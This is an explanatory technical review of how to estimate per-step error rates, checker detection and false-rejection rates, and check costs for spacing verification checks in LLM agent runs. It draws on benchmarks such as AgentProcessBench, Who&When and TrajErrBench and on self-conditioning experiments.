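# Estimating per-step error rates, detection probabilities and check costs for agent runs

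## Which numbers does a model of check placement need?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, issues an action such as a search, a command or an edit, and gets the result back. Small chances of error add up over a long task, and one early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Developers therefore insert checks, points at which a test, a script, a person or another language model inspects the work and accepts or rejects it. Checks take money and time, so too many slow the agent down for little gain, but with too few the agent may do a lot of work based on a mistake.

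Computer scientists know this trade-off from long calculations on large machines, which save their state at intervals (checkpointing) so that a fault does not wipe out days of work. Models of check placement apply the same idea to agents and solve for the spacing of the checks. They need four measured quantities: how often a step goes wrong, how often a check catches a bad step, how often a check rejects good work, and what a check costs.

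### A run of sixteen steps

Suppose an agent takes 16 steps to turn a folder of invoices into a payment report. It finds the folder and reads the invoices in steps 1 to 4, enters the amounts in a spreadsheet in steps 5 to 8, converts currencies and adds up the amounts in steps 9 to 12, and writes and saves the report in steps 13 to 16. Here, a step is one model call and the action it issues, and the whole sequence is a run, or trajectory. Terms differ between sources. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial, its complete record a transcript, and the logic that scores it a grader.

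Sixteen steps is an ordinary length for an agent run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs of tool-using agents and counts each agent message as a step. On its customer-service tasks, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps and failed runs averaged 15.8. Coding runs are longer. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent took 61 actions on average.

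A check after step 8 could be a script that compares the spreadsheet with the totals printed on the invoices. If the script rejects the work, the agent rolls back, which means it returns to the last accepted point and redoes the steps since then. If a check follows every step, rolling back means redoing only that step from the same starting state, which is a retry.

Errors, failed runs and recovered errors are easily confused, so they need separate names. An error is a step that goes wrong although everything before it was right, such as the agent typing 4,150 at step 6 where the invoice has 1,450. If none of the next ten steps checks that invoice again, the report comes out wrong and the run has failed. A recovered error is one the agent notices and corrects. For example, it might open last month's folder at step 2, notice the dates at step 3 and go back, which adds a couple of steps but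 leaves the report correct. Recovered errors and harmless ones are common enough that Fan and colleagues found steps marked incorrect in the successful runs of all four of their task sets.

The error rate depends heavily on which of these a source counts. Fan and colleagues label every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects it, so the slip at step 6 could produce eleven incorrect steps. Research on failure attribution counts fewer errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one, and picks the earliest if there are several. *CORRECT* (2025) uses the same definition, and *EmbodiedLab* (2026) also explicitly excludes errors the agent corrects. A placement model needs the rate of new errors that would stay in the work unless a check found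 them, which falls between these two counts. Including recovered errors puts checks too close together, and counting only decisive errors leaves out any second mistake in the same run.

Even treating an error as a single event is a simplification. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent many times from successive points in its failed runs and recorded how often it still succeeded from each. In most of the 47 failed runs, no single step accounted for as much as half of the drop in success rate. The agent's chances fell over several steps, and an annotator could not call any one of them the error with much confidence.

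With that caveat, the models use five symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Error rate per step: the probability that a step goes wrong, given that every step before it was right | 0.05 |
| d | Detection probability, or recall: the share of wrong steps that the check rejects | 0.6 |
| f | False-rejection rate: the share of sound steps that the check rejects | 0.1 |
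| c | Check cost: what one check uses in tokens, money or time, divided by what one agent step uses | 1 |
| k | Number of steps between checks | to be found |

### The cost of checking every k steps

Take the simplest case, a perfect check (d = 1, f = 0) after every k steps, with rollback whenever it rejects. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the expected cost of each step of finished work, with one agent step as the unit:

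cost per step = (1 + c/k) × (1 − e)^(−k)

One attempt at a stretch of k steps takes k steps and one check, for a total of k + c. The check accepts the stretch only if all k steps were right, which happens with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs (1 − e)^(−k) attempts on average. Multiplying k + c by the average number of attempts and dividing by k gives the formula. The first factor, (k + c)/k, shrinks as k grows because more steps share one check. The second, (1 − e)^(−k), grows with k because a longer stretch is more likely to contain an error, and the agent then throws more work away.

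To find the cheapest spacing, take the logarithm of the cost and set its derivative to zero. This gives k² + ck = c/b, where b = −ln(1 − e), and the positive solution is

k* = (sqrt(c² + 4c/b) − c) / 2

For e = 0.05, b is 0.0513. If a check costs as much as a step (c = 1), k* is 3.94, which rounds to one check every four steps. In the invoice workflow, those checks fall at the end of each phase.

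| Steps between checks (k) | Chance that a stretch passes at the first attempt | Cost per step | Expected cost of the 16-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.11 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.66 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 81% | 1.53 | 24.6 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.70 | 27.1 |
| 16 | 44% | 2.41 | 38.6 |

A single check at the end is the worst choice here, since 56% of first attempts contain an error and each of those means repeating the entire run. Checking every three or five steps would cost barely more than checking every four. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on 16-step arithmetic chains, and it correctly predicted the cheapest spacing.

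When the error rate e and the check cost c are small, k* is close to the square root of c/e, here 4.5. Quadrupling the check cost should then make checks about half as frequent. This is the agent version of J. W. Young's rule for checkpointing, which has an extra factor of two under the root. The factor differs because a crash is detected immediately and loses half an interval of work on average, whereas a silent error is found only at the next check, so the whole interval is lost.

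### When the check itself makes mistakes

Most checks available for agent work let some errors through and reject some sound steps. Suppose such a check follows every step, and after a rejection the agent tries the step afresh until the check accepts an attempt. Zhao and colleagues show that

probability that an accepted step is wrong = e(1 − d) / [(1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)]

The numerator is the probability that an attempt is wrong and the check accepts it. The denominator is the probability that the check accepts an attempt, whether wrong or correct. For example, of 1,000 attempts at e = 0.05, 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A check with d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 rejects 30 of the wrong attempts and 95 of the correct ones. It accepts the other 20 wrong attempts and 855 correct ones, so 20 of the 875 accepted attempts, or 2.3%, are wrong.

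The check cuts the error rate by a little more than half. Over 16 steps, the chance that no error gets into the finished work rises from 44% to 69%. The cost is 2.29 per accepted step, or 36.6 for the run, because the agent needs 1.14 attempts per step and each attempt is checked. Every perfect-check schedule in the table costs less, except the single check at the end, and with this check the report still contains an error nearly a third of the time.

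Only 30 of the 125 rejections were justified, so the check's precision is 24%. Precision is a poor number to put into a placement model because it depends on how common errors are. If e rises to 0.2 while d and f stay the same, the check's precision rises to 60%.

The formula is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that a step is wrong are e/(1 − e); acceptance multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.44 in the example. A check therefore improves the work only if d is larger than f. One that rejects 30% of wrong steps and 30% of sound ones adds cost without improving the work. A second, independent check of the same quality would multiply the odds by 0.44 again and bring the wrong share down to about 1%, but this depends on the checks being independent. Zhao and colleagues found that their LLM checker's acceptance rate varied with the particular answer, so a wrong answer that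 passes one check will probably pass another.

Neither formula covers an imperfect check at the end of a stretch of several steps. For that, d and f would have to describe stretches instead of single steps. We would need to know, for example, how often the check rejects four steps' work when something in it is wrong, and a rate measured on single steps may not apply. Zhao and colleagues calculate the cost of a combination, with an imperfect check after each step and a perfect one every k steps. With a step check that costs 0.2, lets through 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of sound ones, and a perfect check that costs 2, their best combination costs 1.41 per step, against 1.81 for the perfect check alone. With the invoice example's much weaker and costlier step check, the combination costs 2.78 with perfect checks every four steps, against 1.53 for those checks alone.

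The check cost c is harder to specify when a person does the checking. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and saw a recurring sequence: users confirm the result, look through the history for the first wrong step, tell the agent how to fix it, and wait while it redoes the rest. Their model therefore needs separate times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing, along with a success probability for each step. The agent goes back only to the first wrong step, so a late error wastes less work than under full rollback. In a trial with 48 participants, schedules from this model cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end. The trial used a simulated environment with planted errors and fixed accuracy, so it supports the placement method but doesn't show how well anyone can estimate the inputs for a live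 agent.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat errors as independent, which matters most for retries. A retry helps if the first attempt failed by chance. If the agent misread 1,450 because the scan is smudged, it will probably misread it again, and a perfect check would keep rejecting the result. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar even in plain arithmetic, where the error rate varied sharply between problem states. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models check placement with the same kinds of costs and catch rates, states explicitly that results that assume independence do not automatically extend to correlated failures. Catching an error also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. In the multi-agent pipeline of *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a check passed a correction along with each rejected value,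 but the next agent failed to carry the correction forward in 87 of 266 cases.

Both formulas also assume constant rates, so an error is as likely at step 15 as at step 2, and the check detects errors equally well throughout. This assumption is easier to relax. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate varies between two limits, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at those limits. For the invoice run with checks every four steps, an error rate that stays between 3% and 8% gives an expected cost between 22.6 and 27.9. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's rule also holds as a first approximation when the failure rate isn't constant. But even spacing works less well when rates vary. Zhou and colleagues let each step have its own success probability and compute uneven schedules. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient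 Computer-use Agents* (2026) finds that checks every k steps cost more per task than checks triggered by a learned signal on both of its benchmarks, even at the best k.

In both formulas, an error persists until a check catches it. Zhou and colleagues use the same rule, counting every state after a wrong step as wrong. This is accurate for the mistyped invoice, but it overstates the damage for an agent that often notices its own mistakes. Leaving recovered errors out of e corrects for this.

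Rollback also has to be possible, and the cost formula includes no cost for it beyond the repeated work. If step 16 had sent the report by e-mail, no later check could have recalled it. Restoring an earlier state can be difficult even inside a sealed software environment. When Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands of 94 coding runs, 24 didn't reproduce what the agent had originally seen.

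Finally, the formula uses a fixed c, whatever the length of the stretch. That suits a script that looks only at the end result but is a poor fit for an LLM judge (a language model used as a checker), which has more to read when the stretch is longer. If a check costs half a step plus another half for every step it covers, the best spacing falls from 3.9 to 2.4 steps under Zhao and colleagues' version of the formula for such checks. If the whole cost grows in proportion to k, checking after every step has the lowest cost.

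### Where the numbers can come from

The error rate e can be estimated from step labels that people or models give to finished runs, from artificial tasks in which a program scores every step, or from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a benchmark figure and updating it as the agent works. If the benchmark had 5 wrong steps in 100 and the agent then gets 3 of 20 steps wrong, the estimate becomes 8 in 120, or 6.7%. They don't specify how much weight the benchmark should keep.

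To estimate d, one collects wrong steps, either from real runs or planted on purpose (fault injection), and measures the fraction the checker rejects. Doing the same with steps known to be sound gives f. A set of cases with trusted labels is called a calibration set. The cost c comes from token bills and time stamps, or from pilot sessions or interaction logs when the checker is a person.

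## What do step-by-step annotations say about error rates?

The most direct way to estimate the error rate e is to have people read finished runs and mark the steps that went wrong. Some researchers label every step, in both successful and failed runs. Others collect only failed runs and mark one step in each, the decisive error. Dividing marks by steps gives an apparent error rate in both cases, but on the same customer-service runs the first method gives about 30% and the second about 3.5%. Neither is quite the number needed for a placement model.

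### Labelling every step

Fan and colleagues produced the 1,000 runs of AgentProcessBench by giving 200 tasks to five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5. The tasks come equally from four existing benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups), GAIA (harder research questions, with web and file tools), BFCL (sequences of function calls) and tau2-bench (customer service with a simulated user and a written policy). Annotators labelled all 8,509 agent messages.

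Annotators gave each step one of three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misread a tool's output, made up evidence, broke the policy or repeated a failed action without changing anything. A step gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error page. Under the propagation rule, later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent moves on to an unrelated subtask.

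Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. These two figures imply that annotators assigning labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 53% of steps. The pairs settled their disagreements by discussion.

The published 89.1% agreement between annotators covers all steps together, and some of it comes from the propagation rule. Once two annotators agree on where a mistake began, the rule largely determines the labels of the steps after it, so a long run with an early error can add a dozen agreed labels for one shared judgement. The relevant figure for e is how often the annotators agreed on the first wrong step, which is harder to agree on.

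### Marking one step per failed run

Failure-attribution datasets are built for debugging and label which step to blame. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with a fixed orchestrator, a web surfer and a few other specialists. CORRECT-Error has 2,226 failed runs on seven sets of questions. TraceElephant has 218, with 5,898 steps that could be to blame, according to *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026). TrajErrBench, from *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), has 486: 400 customer-service runs from tau2-bench and 86 coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro.

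None of these datasets can give an error rate on its own, because each has exactly one marked error per run. Dividing marked errors by steps therefore gives one over the average run length. That ratio is 11.5% for the 126 CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, 3.7% for TraceElephant and 0.8% for the coding runs in TrajErrBench, which average 119.7 steps. The coding figure is lower because those runs were longer, not necessarily because the agents made fewer mistakes per step.

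The count also has to exclude steps after the decisive error, because e is the chance that a step goes wrong when every earlier step was right. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 3.0 steps came before the decisive error in the CaptainAgent runs. Each run therefore adds four steps to the count on average, three correct and one wrong, so the error rate is 126/504, or 25%.

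That figure is far too high because the sample contains only failed runs, so the denominator omits the sound steps that the same agents took in their successful runs. If the agents had succeeded on half of their tasks, in runs of the same average length (8.7 steps), including those runs would add 1,096 sound steps and lower the rate to 7.9%. With nine successes for every failure, the rate would be 1.2%. The decisive-error labels are equally consistent with all three figures.

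Adding successful runs helps only if the mix is realistic. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled a training set of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. An error rate calculated from it would be right only if the agents really fail in about 59% of runs, and a training set need not preserve the natural ratio. Jin and colleagues also warn that unmarked steps may contain errors, so these steps can't be treated as correct when measuring a checker's false-rejection rate f.

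Jin and colleagues formally define a decisive error as a step where replacing the action with a feasible better one, then letting the agent continue, makes the run succeed. Taken literally, this definition could single out a step that wasn't wrong. In the invoice workflow, the mistake came at step 6, but an unusually careful first step ("read each amount twice") might have saved the run. Qi and colleagues guard against this by requiring annotators to point to an explicit mistake, such as a broken instruction or a contradiction with an earlier observation.

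Annotators also rarely carry out the experiment that the definition describes. For TrajErrBench, they judged from the record which correction would have made the run succeed, without re-running anything. AgenTracer, another attribution project, replays runs to produce labelled failures, and also plants errors in runs. A single replay is still weak evidence, because an agent can succeed or fail by luck from the same starting point.

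### The same runs at 30% and at 3.5%

AgentProcessBench includes successful runs and step counts, so both calculations are possible on the same data. On tau2-bench, 124 runs failed, averaging 15.8 steps, and 126 succeeded, averaging 12.6. That is about 1,959 steps in failed runs and 1,588 in successful runs, or about 3,547 in total.

Annotators labelled 48.0% of the steps in failed runs and 8.0% of the steps in successful runs as wrong. Together these are 940 + 127 = 1,067 of 3,547 steps, or 30.1%. Counting one decisive error per failed run instead gives 124 errors, or 3.5%. The other task sets show the same kind of gap.

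| Task set | Failed runs | Successful runs | Steps (approx.) | Share of steps labelled wrong | One error per failed run, over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89 | 161 | 898 | 40% | 9.9% |
| GAIA | 167 | 83 | 1,635 | 52% | 10.2% |
| BFCL | 148 | 102 | 2,594 | 19% | 5.7% |
| tau2-bench | 124 | 126 | 3,547 | 30% | 3.5% |

(The step counts come from rounded averages and add up to about 2% more than the benchmark's 8,509, so the last digits mean little.)

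The propagation rule accounts for most of the gap. Failed runs on tau2-bench contain 7.6 wrong steps on average, but many of them follow from one mistake. In a run that Fan and colleagues show, the agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up, and every step that relies on the claim is labeled wrong too. These labels are sensible for training a model, because none of those steps deserves credit, but they count the same mistake many times when used to decide where to place checks.

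A weaker agent can even have a smaller share of wrong steps than a stronger one. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five models but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks and so avoided a long run of wrong steps. A developer who treated the share of wrong steps as an error rate would give the weakest model fewer checks.

The spacing between checks depends heavily on the error rate used. If a check costs as much as a step (c = 1) and never makes mistakes, the cost formula gives a check after every step at e = 0.30 and after every five steps at e = 0.035.

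The 3.5% is much closer to what a placement model wants, but it is too low, because its denominator includes the steps that agents took after the decisive error. Those steps were not at risk of a first error, as the run had already gone wrong. The quantity the model needs is the hazard, which can be written for each position t in the run:

h(t) = (runs whose first lasting error is at step t) / (runs that reach step t without a lasting error)

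A lasting error here is one that the agent doesn't repair and that spoils the result. If the hazard is the same at every step, it equals e, and the estimate simplifies to

e = (runs with a lasting error) / (steps up to and including that error, plus all steps of the runs without one)

Assuming that every failed run has a lasting error and no successful run does, the numerator for tau2-bench is 124. The successful runs add 1,588 steps to the denominator. The published averages don't include the number of steps each failed run took before its lasting error, but the possible range for the rate is narrow. The rate would be 124/(124 + 1,588), or 7.2%, if all the errors came at the first step, and 3.5% again if they all came at the last step.

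The step labels allow a better guess. If the wrong steps in a failed run all come at its end, the average run had 8.2 sound steps before the error. That makes 9.2 steps at risk per run, 1,143 for the 124 runs, and a rate of 124/2,731, or 4.5%. Some of the wrong steps may belong to earlier mistakes that the agent repaired, in which case the lasting error came later and the rate is lower. If agents moved on to unrelated subtasks after the lasting error, the labelling rule would mark those steps as sound again, and the rate would be higher. Anyone with the labelled runs could replace this guess with a direct count, but they would have to check by hand whether a return to +1 means a repair or only a change of subtask.

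At any per-step error rate from 3.5% to 7.2%, the best spacing is a check every three to five steps. If the true rate is 4.5%, checking every step because of the 30% figure would cost about 40% more per finished step than the best spacing.

The hazard also covers second mistakes, which a count of decisive errors misses. After a rollback, the agent restarts from sound work with the same hazard as before, so a second mistake needs no separate entry.

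Whether to count errors that the agent repairs depends on how far apart the checks are. The successful tau2-bench runs contain about one wrong step each, and by definition none of those steps spoiled the result. The earlier advice to leave recovered errors out of e is right when checks are far enough apart for the agent to notice its own errors. A check that comes right after an error finds it before the agent does and triggers an unnecessary rollback, so e should be slightly higher when checks are closer together. Counting every wrong step in the successful runs as a separate error would raise the tau2-bench estimate to about 9%.

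Qi and colleagues give a second example of the gap, using a different labelling rule. Three annotators checked all 1,373 steps of 50 failed runs from Who&When and AgentDebugBench (a similar dataset that covers household and shopping simulations). A step counted as an error only if all three marked it independently and could cite evidence. They found errors in 381 steps, or 28%. Counting only one decisive error per run would give 50 steps, or 3.6%.

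Here annotators also recorded what happened to the other 331 errors. The agent later repaired 205 of them, 22 had no effect because nothing relied on them (in one example, the agent counts four search results as two but never uses the number), and 104 persisted to the end. Excluding the repaired and harmless errors lowers the rate from 28% to 11%. That is still too high for a placement model, because it includes errors that follow from earlier ones and comes only from failed runs. Agreement on these categories was also weak, with a kappa of 0.378.

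A single run can contain several errors, as in an airline booking from TrajErrBench. A customer wants to change flights and upgrade to business class within a budget of $200. In step 13 the agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. In step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require the same cabin for the whole reservation. The booking system then rejects the payment, and the agent tries other gift cards and split payments until it hands the customer over to a person in step 45. The human annotators marked step 25. Qi and colleagues' software found nine errors, four of them serious enough to be candidates for the cause. The payment errors after step 25 happened only because the agent was pursuing an upgrade that the rules didn't allow.

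This example also shows that the definition of a step varies between datasets. TrajErrBench numbers every message, including the customer's replies and the tools' responses, so only about half of the 49 steps in this example are the agent's. Its tau2-bench runs average 29.3 steps, while failed runs on the same benchmark average 15.8 in AgentProcessBench, which counts only agent messages. Different models and tasks account for some of the difference, but the counting method alone could change a per-step error rate by a factor of two.

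### Where errors enter

The position of an error determines how much work is lost when a check catches it late, and it may also indicate whether the hazard changes during a run. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' statistics let us compare the decisive-error datasets. The last column is a ratio of two averages, so it describes each dataset as a whole and not a typical run.

| Dataset | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Average steps before the decisive error | Share of the run |
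|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 126 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 34% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 15.2 | 29% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 20.5 | 6.0 | 29% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 29.3 | 11.4 | 39% |
| CORRECT-Error (mean of seven question sets) | 2,226 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 47% |

Who&When and TraceElephant both include CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, but CaptainAgent's errors come relatively later than Magentic-One's in one dataset and earlier in the other. The position of errors is evidently not fixed for a given agent system. It also varies between question sets. In CORRECT-Error, the decisive error comes after 71% of the run on GAIA questions and after 33% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

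In other datasets, errors come early or late depending on the task. In AgentProcessBench, many first errors on HotpotQA and GAIA come at step 1, often because the agent issues a malformed tool call or has no workable search plan. On tau2-bench, first errors tend to come later, when the agent breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request from the customer. Errors in TrajErrBench also come mostly in the middle or late part of the run. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks, in which the agent first collects information from the customer or the code repository and then makes the decisions that can ruin the outcome.

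Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found much earlier origins. They re-read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The origin came before the human-labeled decisive step in 37 of the 88 runs, by a median of three steps. It was the same step in 40 runs and a later one in 11.

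When the failure originated before the step that the human annotator marked, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step only acted on it. When it originated after the marked step, that step was usually a real error that the agents then repaired, and a later error caused the failure.

For placing checks, the error's origin is the better choice, because rollback only works if it returns to a state from before the mistake. Suppose the agent makes a faulty plan at step 2 and acts on it at step 5. A check at step 4 that looks only at finished work will miss the error, and the agent will later roll back to a saved state that contains the faulty plan. Using the origin also raises the estimated hazard, because fewer steps come before the error.

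An important limitation of these results is that the annotator was a language model, Claude. One instance read each run under a four-page written protocol, and Wang and colleagues had no human agreement figure to report. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed (Wang and colleagues left one of the 96 out of the statistics because its final answer turned out to be correct). The origin Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs and 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. People plausibly tend to blame the visible action and miss the assumption behind it, but a model instructed to look for the earliest fault might also find one too readily. A human check on a sample of the 37 origins that Claude placed earlier than the human label would help to separate these explanations.

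Some of the error origins in Wang and colleagues' data don't fit a per-step rate. In 13 of the 95 runs, the error entered during task setup, mostly because CaptainAgent's manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task description. Such an error can happen once per run, however long the run is, so spreading its probability over all the steps would make a long run look riskier than it is. It calls for a separate probability in the model and a check on the task description at the start.

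Early errors do not by themselves show that the hazard falls as a run goes on. If errors were rare and equally likely at every step, the decisive error would come a little before the middle of a failed run on average, and most of the shares in the table are lower than that. But a high constant hazard produces low shares too, since few runs then get far enough to fail late. Mistakes also make runs longer. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a ten-step job and then spends 40 steps trying to recover, its error comes about a tenth of the way through the run, although it was halfway through the work. Distinguishing a falling hazard from these effects requires counting the runs that have not yet gone wrong at each step.

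These papers are also not fully independent evidence. Wang and colleagues, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues all analyse runs from Who&When, and Qi and colleagues took 20 of their 50 pilot runs from it.

The positions of planted errors depend on how they were planted, so they can't show where errors occur naturally. Who&When Pro contains 6,257 failed runs in which researchers inserted the error. Duan and colleagues found that always blaming the last step would be right for 49% of these runs. In TraceElephant, where the failures are natural, the same guess is right for 2%. Planted errors are still useful for testing checkers.

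### Doubtful labels

Exploratory steps are the most common source of ambiguity. An agent that opens three unhelpful web pages before finding a good one has not made a mistake, but it is hard to say when a fourth or fifth attempt becomes one. AgentProcessBench labels such steps neutral, including about 133 on tau2-bench. A stricter annotator who counted all of these as errors would more than double an estimate that assumes one error in each of the 124 failed runs. On GAIA, where agents search the open web, neutral steps are about 9.5% of the total. A placement model should treat neutral steps as sound, since nothing needs undoing. Checkers may still reject them, and those rejections count toward f.

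Long coding runs are hard to label even when annotators only have to find the decisive error. Three annotators per run reached a kappa of 0.91 on the decisive step in the tau2-bench part of TrajErrBench, but 0.67 in the coding part. The coding figure overstates agreement, because Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. Pairs of annotators agreed in 66.7% of cases on the remaining 86 runs, which falls to about 52% with the dropped runs included. The dropped runs are also unlikely to be typical. Annotators are likely to disagree on failures that build up gradually, with no single step to blame, so leaving these out makes errors look more clear-cut than they are.

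In both AgentProcessBench and TrajErrBench, the annotators saw labels suggested by language models before they decided. This saves effort on long runs, but it can bias people towards the models' answers, and it can raise agreement between two annotators because both saw the same suggestions. Fan and colleagues tested for this by having a different group label 100 runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the original annotators. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias. However, the five-point drop could also have occurred because the suggestions led the original annotators to agree on some wrong answers.

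The final labels matched each of the three models that suggested labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, so the annotators often overruled the models. This is stronger evidence in the labels' favour. Annotators also often overruled the models in TrajErrBench, where the three models' choices of decisive step matched the final human label in 53% to 77% of customer-service runs and 31% to 56% of coding runs.

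If models replace the human annotators, those match rates suggest that a majority vote may be no more accurate than the best single model. The models in TrajErrBench had unusually good information, including the details of the failing tests, and one of them matched the human label in 56% of coding runs. If the three models' errors were independent, at least two of them would pick the human label in only 43% of runs, so a vote would do worse than the best model alone. If the models share blind spots, they will agree on the same wrong step, and the vote may look more decisive without being more accurate. A small set of careful human labels can show how large the resulting bias in e is.

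The last problem is that the agent didn't cause some of the failures. In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the orchestrator, the loop had crashed, and the harness (the software that runs the agent) had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They searched all 184 Who&When runs with a simple text scan, which doesn't depend on the language-model annotator, and found this pattern in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and none of the CaptainAgent runs.

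Of the 26 runs, 25 ended with such a made-up answer. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these failures and another agent, mostly the web surfer, for the other 21. Some of the blamed steps may have been real mistakes, but nobody can know whether correcting them would have saved a run that was about to crash anyway. Setting aside all 25 runs reduces the number of decisive errors in this part of Who&When from 58 to 33. A developer who estimates e from their own logs should therefore separate crashes from wrong steps before counting, and give crashes their own rate. More frequent checks on the agent's work would not prevent crashes.

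## Does the error rate stay constant when every step can be scored?

Annotators struggle to mark the first wrong step of a real run, partly because a real step rarely has only one right answer. Researchers can avoid this by designing a task made of hundreds or thousands of easy steps, such as adding a number to a running total, and writing a program that computes the right answer to each one. The program can then count errors at any point in a run without anyone reading through it.

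The baseline for these experiments assumes that every step goes wrong with the same probability e, whatever happened before it, and that the model never repairs a mistake. A task of H steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)^H

If the per-step error rate e is constant, the success rate falls below one half after 69 steps at e = 0.01 and after 693 steps at e = 0.001. The cost formula for evenly spaced checks also assumes a constant e. If e rises during a run, checks should come closer together towards the end, and an e measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones.

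### Errors that stay in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total and reported the result. The prompt contained the values and the instructions, so the model did not need to plan or recall anything from training. Each turn consisted of one message and one reply, and corresponds to an agent step.

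Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters each did 100 runs, with instructions to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that, which doesn't fit the model's nearly perfect first turn.

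Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A single mistake therefore counts only once, unlike in AgentProcessBench. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs got longer, which confirms that the error rate rose.

The fall could come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and scored turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but accuracy improved with size, and models above 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy in all of these models, including the largest, and a larger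 share of errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason before each answer, didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning never referred back to earlier answers, which may be why.

The result with a correct history is the relevant one for placing checks, because it matches the definition of e and a reliable check with rollback keeps the history correct. The falling accuracy in the ordinary runs overstates how much e drifts, because some of those runs had already gone wrong.

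Self-conditioning matters when checks are unreliable, because a missed error makes later errors more likely. Neither cost formula includes this effect. Self-conditioning also matters for retries if the rejected attempt stays in the conversation, because the model's mistake is then part of its input. Removing old turns helped in the running-total task, where Gemma3 12B did better the fewer recent turns it was given, but this works only because the latest total is all the model needs. Asking models to recheck the whole sum at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma models early on but filled their context window sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly gained and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

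Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found signs of self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulator) and 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping). They warn that judging individual steps on these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat an error because it faces the same obstacle each time, so these percentages are weak evidence that the first error caused the later ones.

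### Estimating e from a sample of single steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed the history altogether in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks has to be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes 2^D − 1 moves for D disks. Models that write out the whole solution in one reply usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle without tools, also attributes the difficulty mainly to the number of steps rather than to how hard each one is.

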